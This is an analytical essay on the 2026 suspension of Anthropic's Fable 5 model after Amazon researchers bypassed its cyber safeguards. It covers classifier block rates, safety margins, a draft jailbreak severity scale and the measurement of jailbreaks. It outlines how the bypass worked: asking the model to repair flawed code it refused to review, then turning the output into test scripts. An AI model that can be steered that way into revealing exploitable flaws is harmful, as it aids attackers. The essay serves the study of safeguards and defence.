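On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic considered the underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a public release depended on the safeguards.

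Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government finally gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

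Later that day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the bypass. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The government's decision is therefore weak evidence of how well the new classifier works.

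### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw that nobody has pointed out before it can repair it, so the repair also shows an attacker where the flaw was.

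Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor mainly because other models could do what Fable did. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the flaws the company had seen as relatively simple. A comparison on simple flaws cannot show what the same request would have produced on harder code, where Fable's advantage over other models would matter. Anthropic also calls the behaviour routine defensive work, although its list of what the classifiers should block includes automatic generation of exploits.

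The government has explained its concern only in general terms. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter of 12 June gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the same letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a risk without explaining how the bypass created it.

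David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks added that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Access to Mythos would be a different problem, since anyone who has it has less need to jailbreak Fable.

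The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for the government's restriction. Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous for general release, so if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, officials had reason to act. The argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities, and the public evidence suggests it did not.

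Most of the security experts who commented opposed the order. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 of them signed an open letter saying that other models could review code in a similar way. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*) that banks and other critical services should scan their own systems with the best AI available, and that the United States becomes less safe if its allies cannot. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

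The available evidence suggests that Anthropic was right about this bypass. But Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. There may have been other bypasses. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

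### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

The figure is a block rate for one known technique, measured on a classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop that technique. Like the tests in *Rapid Response*, it shows that a developer can block a particular attack once someone has pointed it out. It does not measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques, or how well it holds up against an attacker who keeps rewording the request until a version gets through. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tested or how much they varied, but it reports that the government's Center for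 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The figure also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often but does not say by how much. Suppose that Fable receives a million harmless coding requests and 100 attempts to use the technique each day, and that the classifier blocks 99 of those attempts. The advertised figure would be 99% regardless of how many harmless requests were also blocked. If the classifier blocks an extra 0.01% of the harmless requests, or 100, about half of the new blocks are mistakes. If it blocks an extra 0.5%, or 5,000, 98% of the new blocks are mistakes.

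Moussouris had predicted that any repair would mainly hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, because ordinary debugging now sometimes goes to a weaker model and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

The repair also makes little difference for the flaws in Amazon's report unless Opus 4.8 refuses the request. Someone who repeats the request now gets a response from Opus, which Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. The repair is useful mainly for harder flaws that only Fable could find, and Anthropic's figure does not show how well the classifier works on those.

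Fable was unavailable for almost 19 days, but Anthropic was negotiating with the government for much of that time and has not said how long the retraining took. The length of the outage is therefore a poor estimate of how long a repair takes.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a network. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The last group is benign work such as debugging. Anthropic wants to block the first two groups, but it deliberately sets the classifiers to also block much of the third and some of the fourth as a safety margin. This margin is larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

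The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks that make a request look slightly more innocent. In a simplified version, s is a request's harm score and τ is the score at which the classifier starts blocking. A disguise lowers the score by δ, so the request gets through if

s − δ < τ.

Suppose that every truly harmful request scores at least 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, a disguise that lowers the score by 0.2 lets some harmful requests through. With a threshold of 0.4, the same disguise only lets through requests that originally scored below 0.6, which are probably harmless. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable by then were minor ones of this kind.

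A strong enough disguise can still cross the margin, as McKenzie and colleagues' automated search did against guards with very low thresholds. A wide margin therefore protects better against casual rewording than against an automated search.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable with almost all requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe in more detail which harmless uses are exempt. Most questions about symptoms or lab results should now reach Fable, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

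The 85% figure includes all redirected requests, even any that the old classifier was right to redirect. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. For the cybersecurity update, Anthropic reported how often the classifier stopped an attack but not how many more harmless requests it blocked. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether either classifier became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just became stricter or more lenient.

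### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. It says this policy does real harm to its relations with customers but allows it to study jailbreaks and respond to them. When someone reports a new technique, the company can search recent conversations for other people who used it and for variations to add to the classifier's training data.

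This makes a limited stateful defence possible. If a technique comes to light six weeks after an attacker last used it, the conversations may be gone. Staff also have to know roughly what to search for, so they could miss an attack unlike any known one even while the data exists.

### A scale for severity

The dispute over Fable was largely about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure severity. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

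An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. CNAS proposed a similar set of criteria a few days earlier:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
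| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long tasks as well as single exchanges? | No separate criterion | Depth |

Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's version, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

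By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably also be rated CJS-0, even though anyone could think of it and use it. An official who believed it gave access to Mythos's abilities would score it high on capability gain too. The scale would have made this disagreement clearer in June, but someone both sides trusted would still have had to measure the capability gain. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

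Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and have asked other developers to help improve it. Anthropic wrote the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but still calls it an early draft. No other developer appears to have formally adopted it.

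### Claims by independent jailbreakers

Some people publish jailbreaks to show that they can. The best known, a pseudonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release by coordinating prompts across several AI agents. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". They may disagree partly about what counts as a jailbreak, since a forbidden answer can show that a safeguard was bypassed and still be of little use to an attacker.

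0DIN (2026), which offers a tool for scanning models for known jailbreaks, blamed Pliny's jailbreak for the government's order. Anthropic and Axios, which were much closer to the events, trace the order to Amazon's report instead.

In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak method but withheld it. Withholding a dangerous method may be responsible, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it works, how many kinds of request it covers or how long it took to find. Such a claim is better treated as a lead for developers to investigate than as evidence that a safeguard has failed.

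A researcher could instead disclose a method privately, but this often works badly. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but participants must sign agreements that can prevent them from discussing their findings even after the company has fixed the flaw. Since the Fable suspension, Anthropic has also accepted reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for that model without such an agreement, but it does not pay for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company.

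They also mention that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues had found none for that model when they searched known techniques.

### Criminal use

There is little public evidence of criminals using jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also cite Russian cybercriminals using jailbreaks.

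These reports give good reason to think the threat is real, but little evidence of how well any particular defence works. People trained to jailbreak models may still fail, or get answers too inaccurate to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say which models or safeguards were involved, and a jailbreak of an old open model would be no evidence about a guard that Anthropic or OpenAI runs today.

Attackers can also avoid a safeguard without defeating it. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026, unauthorised people used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model. Better jailbreak defences on the public version would not have stopped them.

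### Failed attempts and unnoticed successes

The number of jailbreaks that become public depends on three things:

reported jailbreaks = N × p × d.

Here N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed, and d is the share of successes that somebody notices and makes public. Ten reports could come from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate if every success became public. They could also come from a million attempts with the same success rate, which would produce 10,000 successful jailbreaks, if only one success in a thousand became public.

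Case reports rarely give the number of attempts, N, because people seldom publish their failures. The chance that a success is disclosed, d, also varies with the attacker's motives. Pliny gains attention by publicising a success, while a criminal with a working method has good reason to keep it secret. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent enthusiasts and researchers.

In systematic tests, 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, which suggests progress. However, the suspension cut short its tests of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Using a fixed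 set of requests let them calculate a proper success rate, but because they chose the requests and the attacks, the rate does not show how often real attackers succeed.

A company could look for unnoticed jailbreaks by checking a random sample of its stored conversations, including those that triggered no alarm, but it would still miss rare ones. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations and found no successful jailbreaks, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.03%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 300 successful jailbreaks daily.
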